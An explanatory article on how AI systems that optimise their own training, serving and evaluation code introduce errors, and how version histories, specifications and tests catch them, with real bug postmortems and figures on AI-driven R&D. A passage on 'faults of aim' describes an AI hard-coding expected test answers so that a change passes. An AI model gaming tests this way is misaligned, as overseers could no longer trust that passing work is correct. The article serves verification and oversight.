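# Errors an AI introduces while optimising its own software, and how verification can catch them

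## Software that AI systems write for themselves

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant consists of a trained model and a large amount of ordinary computer code around it. Until a few years ago, people wrote practically all of that code. The leading AI companies now let their models write much of it, including code that trains and runs the models themselves. The resulting software can contain mistakes left by human programmers and mistakes the AI introduced while changing the code, often to make it faster or cheaper to run. Software engineers have methods for finding both kinds, collectively called verification. Companies now apply these methods to AI systems, though most of the methods are decades older than those systems.

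### Errors, failures and tests

Suppose a developer wants to compare several versions of a model. Each version has a score, and a short program reports the best one:

```
def best(scores):
    top = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s > top:
            top = s
    return top
```

The program starts with a best score of 0, goes through the list, and replaces the best score whenever it finds a higher one. It returns 7 for the list 3, 7, 5, but for the list −4, −2 it returns 0, which no version scored, because neither number is higher than 0.

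A *specification* is a statement of what a program is supposed to do. Here it might be "given a list of at least one score, return the largest". An *error*, or bug, is a place where the code departs from the specification. This program has one in its second line, where the starting value should have been the first score on the list. A *failure* is the wrong result that appears when the program runs on an input that triggers the error. The error is always present, but it causes a failure only when every score is negative, so a team that scores its models from 0 to 100 could use the program for years without seeing one. If the team then switched to log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, which is never above zero), nearly every run would fail, putting a wrong number in a table without crashing.

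The specification determines whether the line contains an error. If it had guaranteed that all scores lie between 0 and 100, the same line would be correct. Much real software has no written specification, so people argue afterwards about whether some odd behaviour was a bug.

A *test* pairs an input with the result that the specification requires for it. The program passes the test "3, 7, 5 gives 7", and it would pass a million more tests with positive scores. *Verification* is any procedure for establishing whether a program meets its specification, including running tests and mathematical proof. A proof for this program would use the fact that, after the first *k* scores, the value of `top` is the largest of 0, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ. For a list of *n* scores, the program therefore returns max(0, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ), which equals the largest score only if at least one score is zero or above. Anyone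 who attempts the proof will find this error without having to guess which test would expose it. A *checker* is whatever determines whether a change to a program is accepted. It can be a suite of tests, a proof checker, a statistical test, or a person who reads the code.

### The layers of an AI system

A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of numbers, called *weights*, and a recipe for combining them with an input. *Training code*, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It gives the model examples, computes a loss *L* (a measure of how far the model's output is from the desired one) and shifts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, a training step replaces *w* by *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small number that sets the step size. The code repeats this step very many times.

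*Serving code* runs the finished model for its users. It loads the weights into memory, groups incoming requests, and passes the arithmetic to *processor routines* (also called kernels), short programs written for one type of chip that do the matrix multiplications that take up most of a model's running time. The *harness* is the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When a coding assistant opens a file, the model only writes text requesting the file, and the harness opens it. *Evaluation code* sets tasks for a model and scores the answers. The program above is a short piece of evaluation code.

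An AI with access to the files can edit all of these layers except the weights as it would any other program, by reading the old version, writing a new one and running it. It can't edit the weights this way because nobody can look at a single weight and tell what it should have been. Instead, it changes them by editing the training code, settings or data and rerunning the training. Serving code also often rounds the weights to save memory, which changes them without any training. An error in a single line of training code can affect every weight in a model, and correcting the line afterwards does not correct a model already trained with it.

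An *AI's own software* is the code it runs on, plus the code that trains, serves, tests or equips it or its successor. The definition includes successors because a model that edits training code usually changes the next model, not itself.

AI systems work better on some of the layers than on others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of the company's internal measurements from November 2026, gives success rates for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Working on their own, the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required new code for serving models. The agents therefore did worst on serving code, where optimisation is especially valuable because a saving in time or memory recurs with each request. These are the company's own estimates, and they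 count completed tasks, not errors that reached the final code. Still, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Optimisation

In machine learning, "optimisation" often refers to training, because training minimises a loss. Programmers use the word to mean making a program use less time, memory or money while still giving the same results. The full name for this is *behaviour-preserving optimisation*.

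If scores in the scoring program run from 0 to 100, nothing can beat a perfect score, so searching the rest of a long list after finding one wastes time. A programmer or an AI might add a line that ends the loop as soon as `top` reaches 100. On many lists the new program finishes sooner, and it returns the same result as the old one. The old program is the *reference version*, whose behaviour is the standard for the new one. However, the two agree only as long as no score exceeds 100. If the team later introduces bonus points, and one version of the model gets 100 and the next on the list gets 104, the faster program returns 100 where the old one would have returned 104. Programmers call this a *regression*, meaning that something that worked in the previous version now fails. The change also leaves the incorrect starting value of 0 in place.

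Work of this kind is routine in AI development, and people already do it with AI systems. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used such a task in a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to reduce the runtime of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note, but it does show a model helping to optimise training code, and the newer model helping considerably more than the older one.

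### Three levels of self-improvement

The idea of software that improves itself is much older than language models. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three levels of self-improvement.

*Self-modification* changes a program's code without making the program any better. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to avoid detection while the underlying algorithm stays the same. *Self-improvement* makes a program better within a more or less fixed design. A genetic algorithm, for instance, generates variants of a solution, scores them and keeps the best. Yampolskiy expected the gains at this level to shrink quickly. In his example, a program that optimises other programs for speed is applied to its own source code. The first pass might yield a 20% gain, the second 3%, and after a few more there would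 be nothing left to gain. *Recursive self-improvement* requires that the system also get better at improving itself. Each version is better than the last at producing its successor, and the process may replace the whole algorithm several times. Buying more memory does not qualify, because it does not make the system better at improving itself.

An AI that only speeds up its own serving code is therefore at the middle level. Yampolskiy counted such efficiency gains as improvement as long as the algorithm stayed functionally equivalent from one generation to the next, which is close to what programmers mean by optimisation. He thought this standard worked poorly for general-purpose intelligent software, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better.

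He also distinguished *direct* recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications itself, from an *indirect* form, in which people and AI systems, or several AI systems, make them together. He described two ways a system can find improvements. It can search for a program that it can prove is better, as theoretical designs called Gödel machines would, or it can use whatever engineering skill it has to build a replacement and test it. Today's coding agents work in the second way, so confidence in their changes depends on how good the tests are.

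In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote that recursive self-improvement was purely theoretical and that no working software of the kind was known to exist. That description is now out of date, but current systems achieve only a partial form of recursive self-improvement.

### What exists now

The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 describes how people and AI agents currently divide research work. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls this the automation of AI research and development (R&D), and reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention. By that definition, recursive self-improvement does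 not exist yet. In Yampolskiy's terms, current practice is an incomplete case of the indirect form.

According to *When AI builds itself* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The 80% figure is also limited because it measures only who typed the code, and an engineer at Anthropic typically directs Claude and reviews the result.

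A second figure measures more directly who does the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Inc. Russia, this means Claude did the main part of those research tasks under human supervision. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the work, and the company had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its own models made the ratings behind the 26%.

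METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the one detailed examination by outsiders. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. The blogger thezvi quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with significant uncertainty, and is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster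 growth in computing power for training. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came primarily from AI assistance and less from work that AI did alone.

The doubling is less certain than the headlines suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Self-reports don't help much in settling the figure. In informal polls mentioned in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic also removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic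 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check, but argued that publishing the evidence would have shown others how to go faster.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this determination on what it expects of future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

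Results have been weaker when researchers have removed the human collaborators. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human-authored technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included a task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Since evaluations are a form of verification, this result suggests that AI systems have so far become better at producing changes than at devising ways to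 judge them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on his essay.

People still choose the goals and approve the changes, but the volume of code is making approval harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code. In a letter to the British prime minister, summarised by Inc. Russia, the heads of AISI wrote that if AI systems produced more code and experiments than people could check, companies would have to hand the checking to other AI systems. They said errors missed in that process could affect the development of later models.

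## Inherited errors and self-introduced errors

To tell which errors an AI inherited from human programmers and which it introduced itself, a reviewer needs a record of the program's versions, a specification, and a rule for recognising the same error in two versions.

People wrote the first version of the software, P₀, and the AI made each later version (P₁, P₂ and so on) by editing the one before. The specification S defines which results are acceptable for each permitted input. An *inherited error* is a violation of S that is present in P₀ and remains in a later version Pₙ. A *self-introduced error* is a violation of S that the AI adds when it edits Pₖ to produce Pₖ₊₁.

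Tracking an error from one version to the next works better by results than by line numbers, because an AI may move code, rename variables or translate the program into another language. Let F(P) be the set of permitted inputs for which program P gives an unacceptable result. An input that is in F(P) for every version P from P₀ to Pₙ is a sign of an inherited error. An input that is in F(Pₖ₊₁) but not in F(Pₖ) is a sign of a self-introduced error.

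A single edit can also make an old error affect more inputs. The scoring program that starts with a best score of 0 returns 0 for the list −4, −2, when it should return −2. If an AI changed the starting value to 10, the program would still fail on that list and would also fail on 3, 7, 5, for which it used to return 7 correctly. The failure on −4, −2 is inherited and the failure on 3, 7, 5 is self-introduced, although the same line causes both. An error that the AI repairs in P₃ and reintroduces in P₇ counts as self-introduced from P₇ on, even if a person first made it.

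In practice, people and AI systems edit the same files in turn, so the definitions apply to one edit at a time. A person's mistake in P₄ is an inherited error for every later AI edit, and an AI's mistake in P₅ remains self-introduced even after a person has edited P₆.

### Finding the first failing version

Software teams store every version of a program in a version-control system such as Git. When the current version fails on an input, a programmer can run the older versions on the same input to find the first one that fails. If that version is P₀, the error is inherited. Otherwise, the edit that produced that version introduced the error.

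Suppose an AI has made eight edits to the scoring program. Seven of them rename variables, add comments and so on. The fifth is the optimisation that ends the loop once `top` reaches 100:

```
def best(scores):
    top = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s > top:
            top = s
        if top >= 100:
            break
    return top
```

The specification is still "given a list of at least one score, return the largest". Users report two failures in P₈. It returns 0 for the list −4, −2, and it returns 100 for the list 100, 104. A single run of P₀ shows that the first error is inherited, because P₀ also returns 0 for −4, −2. For 100, 104, P₀ correctly returns 104, so one of the edits introduced the second error. The programmer tries the middle version, P₄, which returns 104, so the error came later. P₆ returns 100, so the fifth or sixth edit introduced it. P₅ also returns 100, which makes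 it the first failing version, and comparing it with P₄ shows the two added lines.

Each run halves the number of suspect edits, so a search through *N* edits takes about log₂ *N* runs, which is three for eight edits and about ten for a thousand. Git automates this search with `git bisect`.

The halving works only if the result changes once. If a failure comes and goes from version to version, the search still finds an edit that turned a pass into a failure, but perhaps not the latest one. Each version must also give the same result every time it runs, which it often doesn't. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish "solid" faults (their word for errors in the code), which a programmer can trigger at will, from "elusive" ones, which depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. They judge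 that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive. A version that fails in one run out of ten has about a 5% chance of passing 29 runs in a row, and one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the history.

The search also needs a failing input to start from, so it can classify only errors that someone has already found. It finds the edit after which a failure appears, which is not always the edit that contains the error.

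### Dormant errors and removed safeguards

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it. Suppose the AI switches the evaluation code to log-probabilities, and the results table then shows a score of 0 that no model achieved. If the programmer searches the history by running the whole evaluation, the AI's version is the first to fail, but if they run `best` alone on a list of negative numbers, it already fails in P₀.

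Whether the error is inherited or self-introduced depends on the specification of `best`. If the specification allows any list of scores, the error is inherited, because the AI used the function as documented. If it allows only scores from 0 to 100, the error is self-introduced, because the AI called the function with forbidden inputs. If nobody wrote a specification, the version history can't show which kind of error it is.

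In a harder variant, P₀ includes a check that stops the evaluation whenever a list contains no positive score. No list has ever triggered the check, and the AI deletes it to save time. P₀ as a whole never reported a false score, but the version without the check does. Avižienis and colleagues point out that unintended redundancy can keep a fault from causing a failure, and that a system without any redundancy is hard or impossible to build. Much optimisation consists of removing work that looks unnecessary, so an optimiser is likely to remove some of this accidental protection.

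The failure here has one inherited cause, the wrong starting value, and one self-introduced cause, the deletion of the check. This is consistent with the definitions, which classify errors rather than failures. Investigators often trace a system failure to several coexisting faults, according to Avižienis and colleagues, and those faults need not all have the same author.

### Copied mistakes

An AI might also translate the scoring program into a faster programming language and keep the starting value of 0. Every line is new, but the program still returns 0 for −4, −2, so the error is inherited. The translation was faultless as a behaviour-preserving optimisation. If the AI's instructions also told it to fix any bugs it came across, it failed to do something it should have done, which Avižienis and colleagues would call an omission, but the error is still inherited.

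Tracking errors by their results also avoids Yampolskiy's question of what "self" refers to once recursive self-improvement (RSI) has replaced most of a system's source code. He proposed avoiding the question by reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement". Whatever "self" refers to, an error can persist after all the lines that first contained it have been replaced.

Some copied mistakes come from outside the program. In *Architectures of Error*, a philosophical comparison of human and AI programming, Chacón Sartori (2025) notes that language models can reproduce insecure patterns common in public code. He also imagines a script that prepares training data and replaces every `cout`, C++'s standard output command, with Python's `print`. A model trained on that data would consistently write faulty C++.

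When an AI brings such a habit into a program that did not have the problem before, the error is self-introduced, even though the model learned the habit from code written by people. The version history records when an error entered the program. The origin of the habit is a separate question with a separate remedy, since correcting the program leaves the model just as likely to make the same mistake in the next file. Similarly, when the AI copies a flawed function from one part of P₀ to another, the original error is inherited and the copy is self-introduced.

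### Approval, instructions and compilers

Suppose an engineer reads the edit that ends the loop early, sees nothing wrong and approves it. The error is still self-introduced, because it entered through the AI's edit, but the approval affects who is responsible. Chacón Sartori argues that responsibility has to rest with the people who test and integrate AI-written code, since a model cannot be held to account as a colleague can. The engineer's oversight is a second fault, in the review process rather than the program.

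If, however, the engineer told the AI to stop the loop at 100, the mistake is the engineer's, because the AI only carried out a person's design decision. Version-control systems record who submitted an edit, and sometimes that an AI wrote it, but seldom who decided on it. Counting the two kinds of error from a company's version-control records would therefore attribute too many to the AI.

Sometimes the fault lies in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, rather than in the old or new code. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) considers correct source code that a faulty compiler mistranslates, and attributes the failure to the compiler. An AI could write a correct optimisation using a construct that no earlier version used and that the compiler mistranslates. The search through the versions would then end at the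 AI's edit. To find out whether the compiler is at fault, a programmer has to translate the same program, Pₖ₊₁, with a different compiler. If it then works, the original compiler is probably at fault. If the AI has edited the compiler, the same definitions apply to the compiler's own versions.

### Wrong specifications and exploited tests

So far S has been the fixed standard, but S can also be wrong. Suppose the evaluation records a crashed run as 999, and the specification requires only that the program return the largest number. An AI that meets this specification will report the crashed run as the best model. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "specification fault" for a mismatch between what a system is for and the written description of that purpose. They add that people may notice such a fault only after a failure, and may then disagree about whether it was a failure.

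Measured against the specification S, the program contains neither inherited nor self-introduced errors. The error is in S itself. It is inherited if people wrote the flawed requirement and the AI kept it, and self-introduced if the AI dropped a requirement while rewriting the documentation or the tests. The distinction therefore also applies to specifications, but errors in them have to be judged against what people wanted, which is harder to determine than what a text says.

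A specification can also change while the program stays the same. If the team drops a guarantee that no score exceeds 100, the early exit becomes wrong, and the change to S introduced the error. A search through the versions must therefore use the same S throughout.

The last hard case does need a third class. An AI has to make `best` faster, and the team will accept any version that passes its three tests. The AI stores the three expected answers and returns them when it recognises the test lists. The program is now very fast but fails on nearly every other list. If we compare only the versions, this is a self-introduced error, because Pₖ handled those lists correctly and Pₖ₊₁ does not. But if the AI knew the tests could not distinguish stored answers from a correct program and deliberately exploited that, it made no mistake, because the edit did what the AI intended. This is a *fault of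 aim*, in addition to the human error of using an inadequate set of tests.

The fault categories of Avižienis and colleagues have no good place for an AI knowingly gaming a test. They separate malicious faults, which someone introduces to cause harm, from nonmalicious ones, and divide the nonmalicious ones into unintended slips and deliberate bad decisions. The deliberate ones generally come from trade-offs for performance, convenience or cost, and the developers do not realise at the time that their decision is a fault. An AI that knowingly games a test need not intend harm, but it has not made an innocent trade-off either.

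A slip and a fault of aim look the same in the version history, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as code that refers to specific test inputs, or written reasoning in which the model describes the gap in the tests. Whether "knowingly" applies to a model at all is also debatable. Chacón Sartori attributes insecure AI-written code to statistical side effects and denies that models have intentions like human malice. He still recommends Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever that helps to predict it. That is enough for classifying errors, because the two kinds lead to different predictions. If the team adds a fourth test, a slip will remain in the code, where the new test may catch it, whereas an AI that aims to pass the tests will probably store a fourth answer. Where the evidence is missing, it seems best to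 record the edit as a self-introduced error and leave the question of aim open.

### Earlier classifications

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two options, and consider 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. They would classify the wrong starting value in `best` as a development fault that is internal to the system, human-made, located in software, nonmalicious, unintended, accidental and permanent.

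The early exit in P₅ gets the same description except under cause, where the scheme offers only "natural" and "human-made". Natural faults are hardware faults that arise without human participation, such as from wear or radiation, and human-made faults result from human actions. Neither describes a mistake that an AI makes in a program. The closest fit is the remark that some faults enter during development because the tools people made are faulty. On that reading, an AI is a tool and its errors ultimately belong to its makers.

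Other parts of the scheme fit better. Avižienis and colleagues allow for maintainers that are "humans or other systems", and they count every modification of a system in use as development. An error that an AI introduces while optimising live serving code is therefore a development fault. They do assume that maintenance involves an agent outside the system, whereas an AI that edits its own harness is both the maintainer and part of the system being maintained. But they also permit drawing a wider boundary around the system and whoever repairs it.

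They also distinguish accidents from incompetence, meaning harmful mistakes by people who lack the skill for the job, and apply the idea to organisations as well. Their example is a failed project to replace the American air traffic control system, which wasted $1.5 billion. The distinction also applies fairly well to AI systems. OpenAI's agents, for example, usually fail when they have to write new serving code on their own. If a company let them do so without review, it would be hard to call the resulting errors accidents.

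Floridi and colleagues, writing on the philosophy of artefacts, say that an artefact *dysfunctions* when it does its job less well than others of its type, like a car's starter motor that has lost some teeth. It *misfunctions* when it does its job but has an avoidable, harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but burns the user's hand. They argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because all copies contain the same instructions, so any failure comes from the design, the specification or the hardware. For example, if a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but wrote code that adds them, every copy adds them correctly.

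Floridi and colleagues argue that a program, as a type, can misfunction only in comparison with another program that has the same function but lacks the side effect. They note that a new version of a program may be a different design rather than another copy of the old one. When an AI introduces an error while editing its own software, the better program is Pₖ, the version before the edit. For an inherited error, there may never have been a better version. Floridi and colleagues met a similar objection about a world with only one word processor, and replied that the specification describes a better program that could exist. Comparison with the specification can therefore reveal both kinds of error, while comparison with the previous version reveals only self-introduced ones. Comparing versions works only where both are supposed to do the same thing, so it cannot check features the AI changed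 on purpose.

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, dispute the claim that software failures without a hardware cause are always design errors. They object that it assumes the engineer has complete control and the program is self-contained. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and processes take part in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without any design error or hardware failure. On their website, Understanding Software (2025), they add that the questions of what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally have no single clear answer.

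This is a fair objection to any scheme meant to find a single cause for every failure. The more modest version-history test assigns an error when a programmer can reproduce the failure with the compiler, libraries and hardware held fixed. Otherwise, the error may remain unassigned.

Early lists of AI risks did not separate inherited errors from self-introduced ones. In 2015 the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz set out five classes of near-term risk in Communications of the ACM: bugs, cybersecurity, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" (a program following a bad specification to the letter), shared autonomy and socioeconomic impacts. They described bugs as programming errors in AI software, and introduced them by discussing errors in ordinary software, some of which have caused deaths. Their description covers errors no matter who or what made them. Yampolskiy, writing in the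 same year, treated errors in software that rewrites itself as a separate concern.

### Whether people and AI systems make different mistakes

Chacón Sartori defines an "architecture of error" as the set of causes within a programmer, human or artificial, that produces its typical failures. He attributes people's errors to the way they think and a language model's to statistical prediction, and he compares the two in four respects.

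| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the code | Misunderstandings, slips of reasoning or memory | Code that looks plausible but is illogical, or that calls functions that do not exist |
| Security | Oversights, optimism, deadline pressure, sometimes malice | Insecure patterns from training data, blindness to new kinds of attack |
| Limits of knowledge | Limited memory, faulty mental picture of a large system | Limited text window, poor results on unfamiliar problems |
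| Consistency | Variation with experience and fatigue, reasoning that people can partly reconstruct | Random variation between runs, reasoning that is hard to trace |

He anticipates the objection that people also rely on pattern-matching and that AI systems may come to reason more as people do. He replies that the similarities are superficial and that people have better ways to adapt and correct themselves. That part of the argument is now dated. He wrote that a model cannot recognise its own failures unless a person defines what counts as one, but coding agents now routinely run tests and repair what fails. His narrower point, that a person must define failure, still holds where people wrote the tests.

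His evidence is also thin. He describes one demanding task, a program that must assign interdependent jobs to up to hundreds of workers running at once, and reports critical failures by the leading models of early 2025. He gives no error counts and no results from human programmers on the same task. His contrast may well be right for invented functions, which a person would seldom write. It fits the early exit in P₅ less well, because a human programmer in a hurry could easily have written the same two lines and left unchecked the assumption that no score exceeds 100.

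## How optimisation breaks working software: documented cases

The few ways to make a program faster are to skip work that looks unnecessary, reuse an earlier result, reorder steps, or calculate less precisely. Each is safe under some condition, which the programmer often has to infer from the code because nobody wrote it down. If the condition doesn't always hold, the new version is fast and correct on ordinary inputs but wrong on those that violate it.

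The simplest result is a lost corner case, an unusual input that the old version handled and the new one does not. One example is the scoring program that stops at 100 and so misses a score of 104. Another can occur in a routine that processes scores in blocks of eight because the chip can compare eight numbers at once. A list of 20 scores makes two full blocks with four scores left over. If the programmer forgets the leftovers, the routine still works for lists of 8, 16 or 24 scores, so it will pass tests that use only such lists.

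Most published cases from 2025 and 2026 involve other mechanisms. In several of them, an AI certainly or probably wrote the faulty change, but the sources often omit who wrote it.

### An action that should happen once

Some optimisations perform an action only once after a particular event, such as clearing old data from a store after a long pause. The program then has to record whether it has already performed that action.

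Anthropic got this wrong in Claude Code, its coding assistant. Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and Claude Code normally keeps it in the conversation history so that Claude can later see why it made each edit. The servers cache recent sessions to avoid reprocessing the same text with every request. They drop a session from the cache after a period of inactivity, so the first request after a long break is slow and expensive.

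Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change of 26 March 2026 that was supposed to make this first request cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would remove the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Instead, it removed old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. This sketch is not Anthropic's code, but it fails in the same way:

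```
if idle_minutes > 60:
    clear_old = True
if clear_old:
    history = keep_latest_reasoning(history)
send(history)
```

The first long pause sets `clear_old` to true, and nothing sets it back to false. A one-line reset after the clearing step would fix the bug.

From then on, each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude Code treated it as a new turn, and Claude lost reasoning from the current task too. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The bug also increased the costs the change was meant to reduce. Claude Code kept removing parts of the history, so later requests missed the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

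The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code separately), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. An obvious test could easily have missed the bug, because the correct and faulty versions treat the first request after a pause identically. To catch it, a test has to let a session go idle, resume it and inspect at least a second request.

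Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One concerned message queues and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers had.

On 4 March Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times, a change it reversed on 7 April after complaints. Because different changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of the caching bug and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after release. It says user reports made it possible to find and fix the problems.

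In a third change, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Unlike the caching change, this one was bound to change what Claude wrote, and the mistake was to assume that shorter answers would not affect the quality of the code Claude produced.

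After fixing the caching bug, Anthropic gave the faulty change to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the repositories needed for context, Opus 4.7, which was released after the fix, found the bug, and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, in a change Anthropic chose because it contained that bug, and Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

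Anthropic does not say whether a person or Claude wrote the change. Claude wrote most of the code that the company merged two months later, so it could plausibly have written this change, but that overall share is not enough to establish who wrote a particular edit. The case shows how an optimisation can get past many layers of checking, but not that an AI introduced the error.

### Changed precision and a removed safeguard

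Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits. Using fewer digits saves time and memory, and the rounding errors are usually too small to matter, except when a program compares two numbers that should be equal but that it has rounded differently.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug in the code that picks Claude's next *token*, a word or part of a word. The model gives each token a probability, and the serving code chooses among the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that on Google's TPU chips the code occasionally dropped the most likely token, even at the setting where it should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

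The cause was a mixture of precisions. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Suppose the likeliest token has a probability of 0.4010. In the 16-bit format this becomes 0.4004. If one operation finds the maximum at 32 bits and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that maximum, the likeliest token fails the comparison with itself. (The figures are illustrative, but disagreement of this kind is what Anthropic found.)

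In late August 2025, Anthropic released a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem and removed the workaround as no longer needed. However, the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate routine that the code used to find the likeliest tokens quickly. The routine was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Anthropic traced this to a latent bug in XLA, the compiler that translates the code for TPUs.

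Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back for that model on 4 September, after nine or ten days. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group had all missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where it occurred. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

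Anthropic then switched to the exact routine and accepted a small loss of efficiency. During the investigation, its engineers found that the exact routine no longer had the heavy performance penalty that once justified the approximation, so the optimisation had stayed in use after most of the reason for it was gone.

In this case, a compiler error corrupted the output, and that error existed before the edit that exposed it. Removing the workaround was a second cause, like deleting the check in the scoring program. Anthropic does not say who wrote the rewrite.

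The second problem in the same weeks was a misconfigured performance optimisation on some TPU servers, which occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, from 25 August until Anthropic undid the change on 2 September. In the third problem, some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to the distribution of traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour.

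### Slips in moving and merging code

*Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what it does, and programmers often do it before or alongside an optimisation. A person moving a block of code to another file normally cuts and pastes it, but a language model often writes the block out again and can change a word in the process.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes a case in which an AI did this. While moving a piece of code from one file to another, the model replaced the keyword `break` with `continue`. In a loop, `break` means "stop the loop" and `continue` means "go on to the next round". The code might have looked like this:

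```
while True:
    item = fetch()
    if item is None:
        log("fetch failed")
        break
    process(item)
```

With `break`, the program records a failed fetch and stops, but with `continue` it retries, writing the same message forever if the fetch keeps failing. In the real case, the loop crashed the system.

The mistake is hard to spot by eye. Diff tools typically show moved code as a deleted block in one file and an added block in another, so a reviewer has to compare the two word by word. The compiler also accepts the mistake, because `continue` is valid there. The line runs only after something else has gone wrong, so tests are less likely to cover it.

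One commenter on the post was surprised that the team had relied on reading the code, when running the same automated tests on the old and new versions would have been more robust. Another, David Leppik, reported that the tool's makers wanted to let the model cut and paste, which would remove this source of error. Schneier thinks that patches can fix this exact failure but that the larger problem is much harder.

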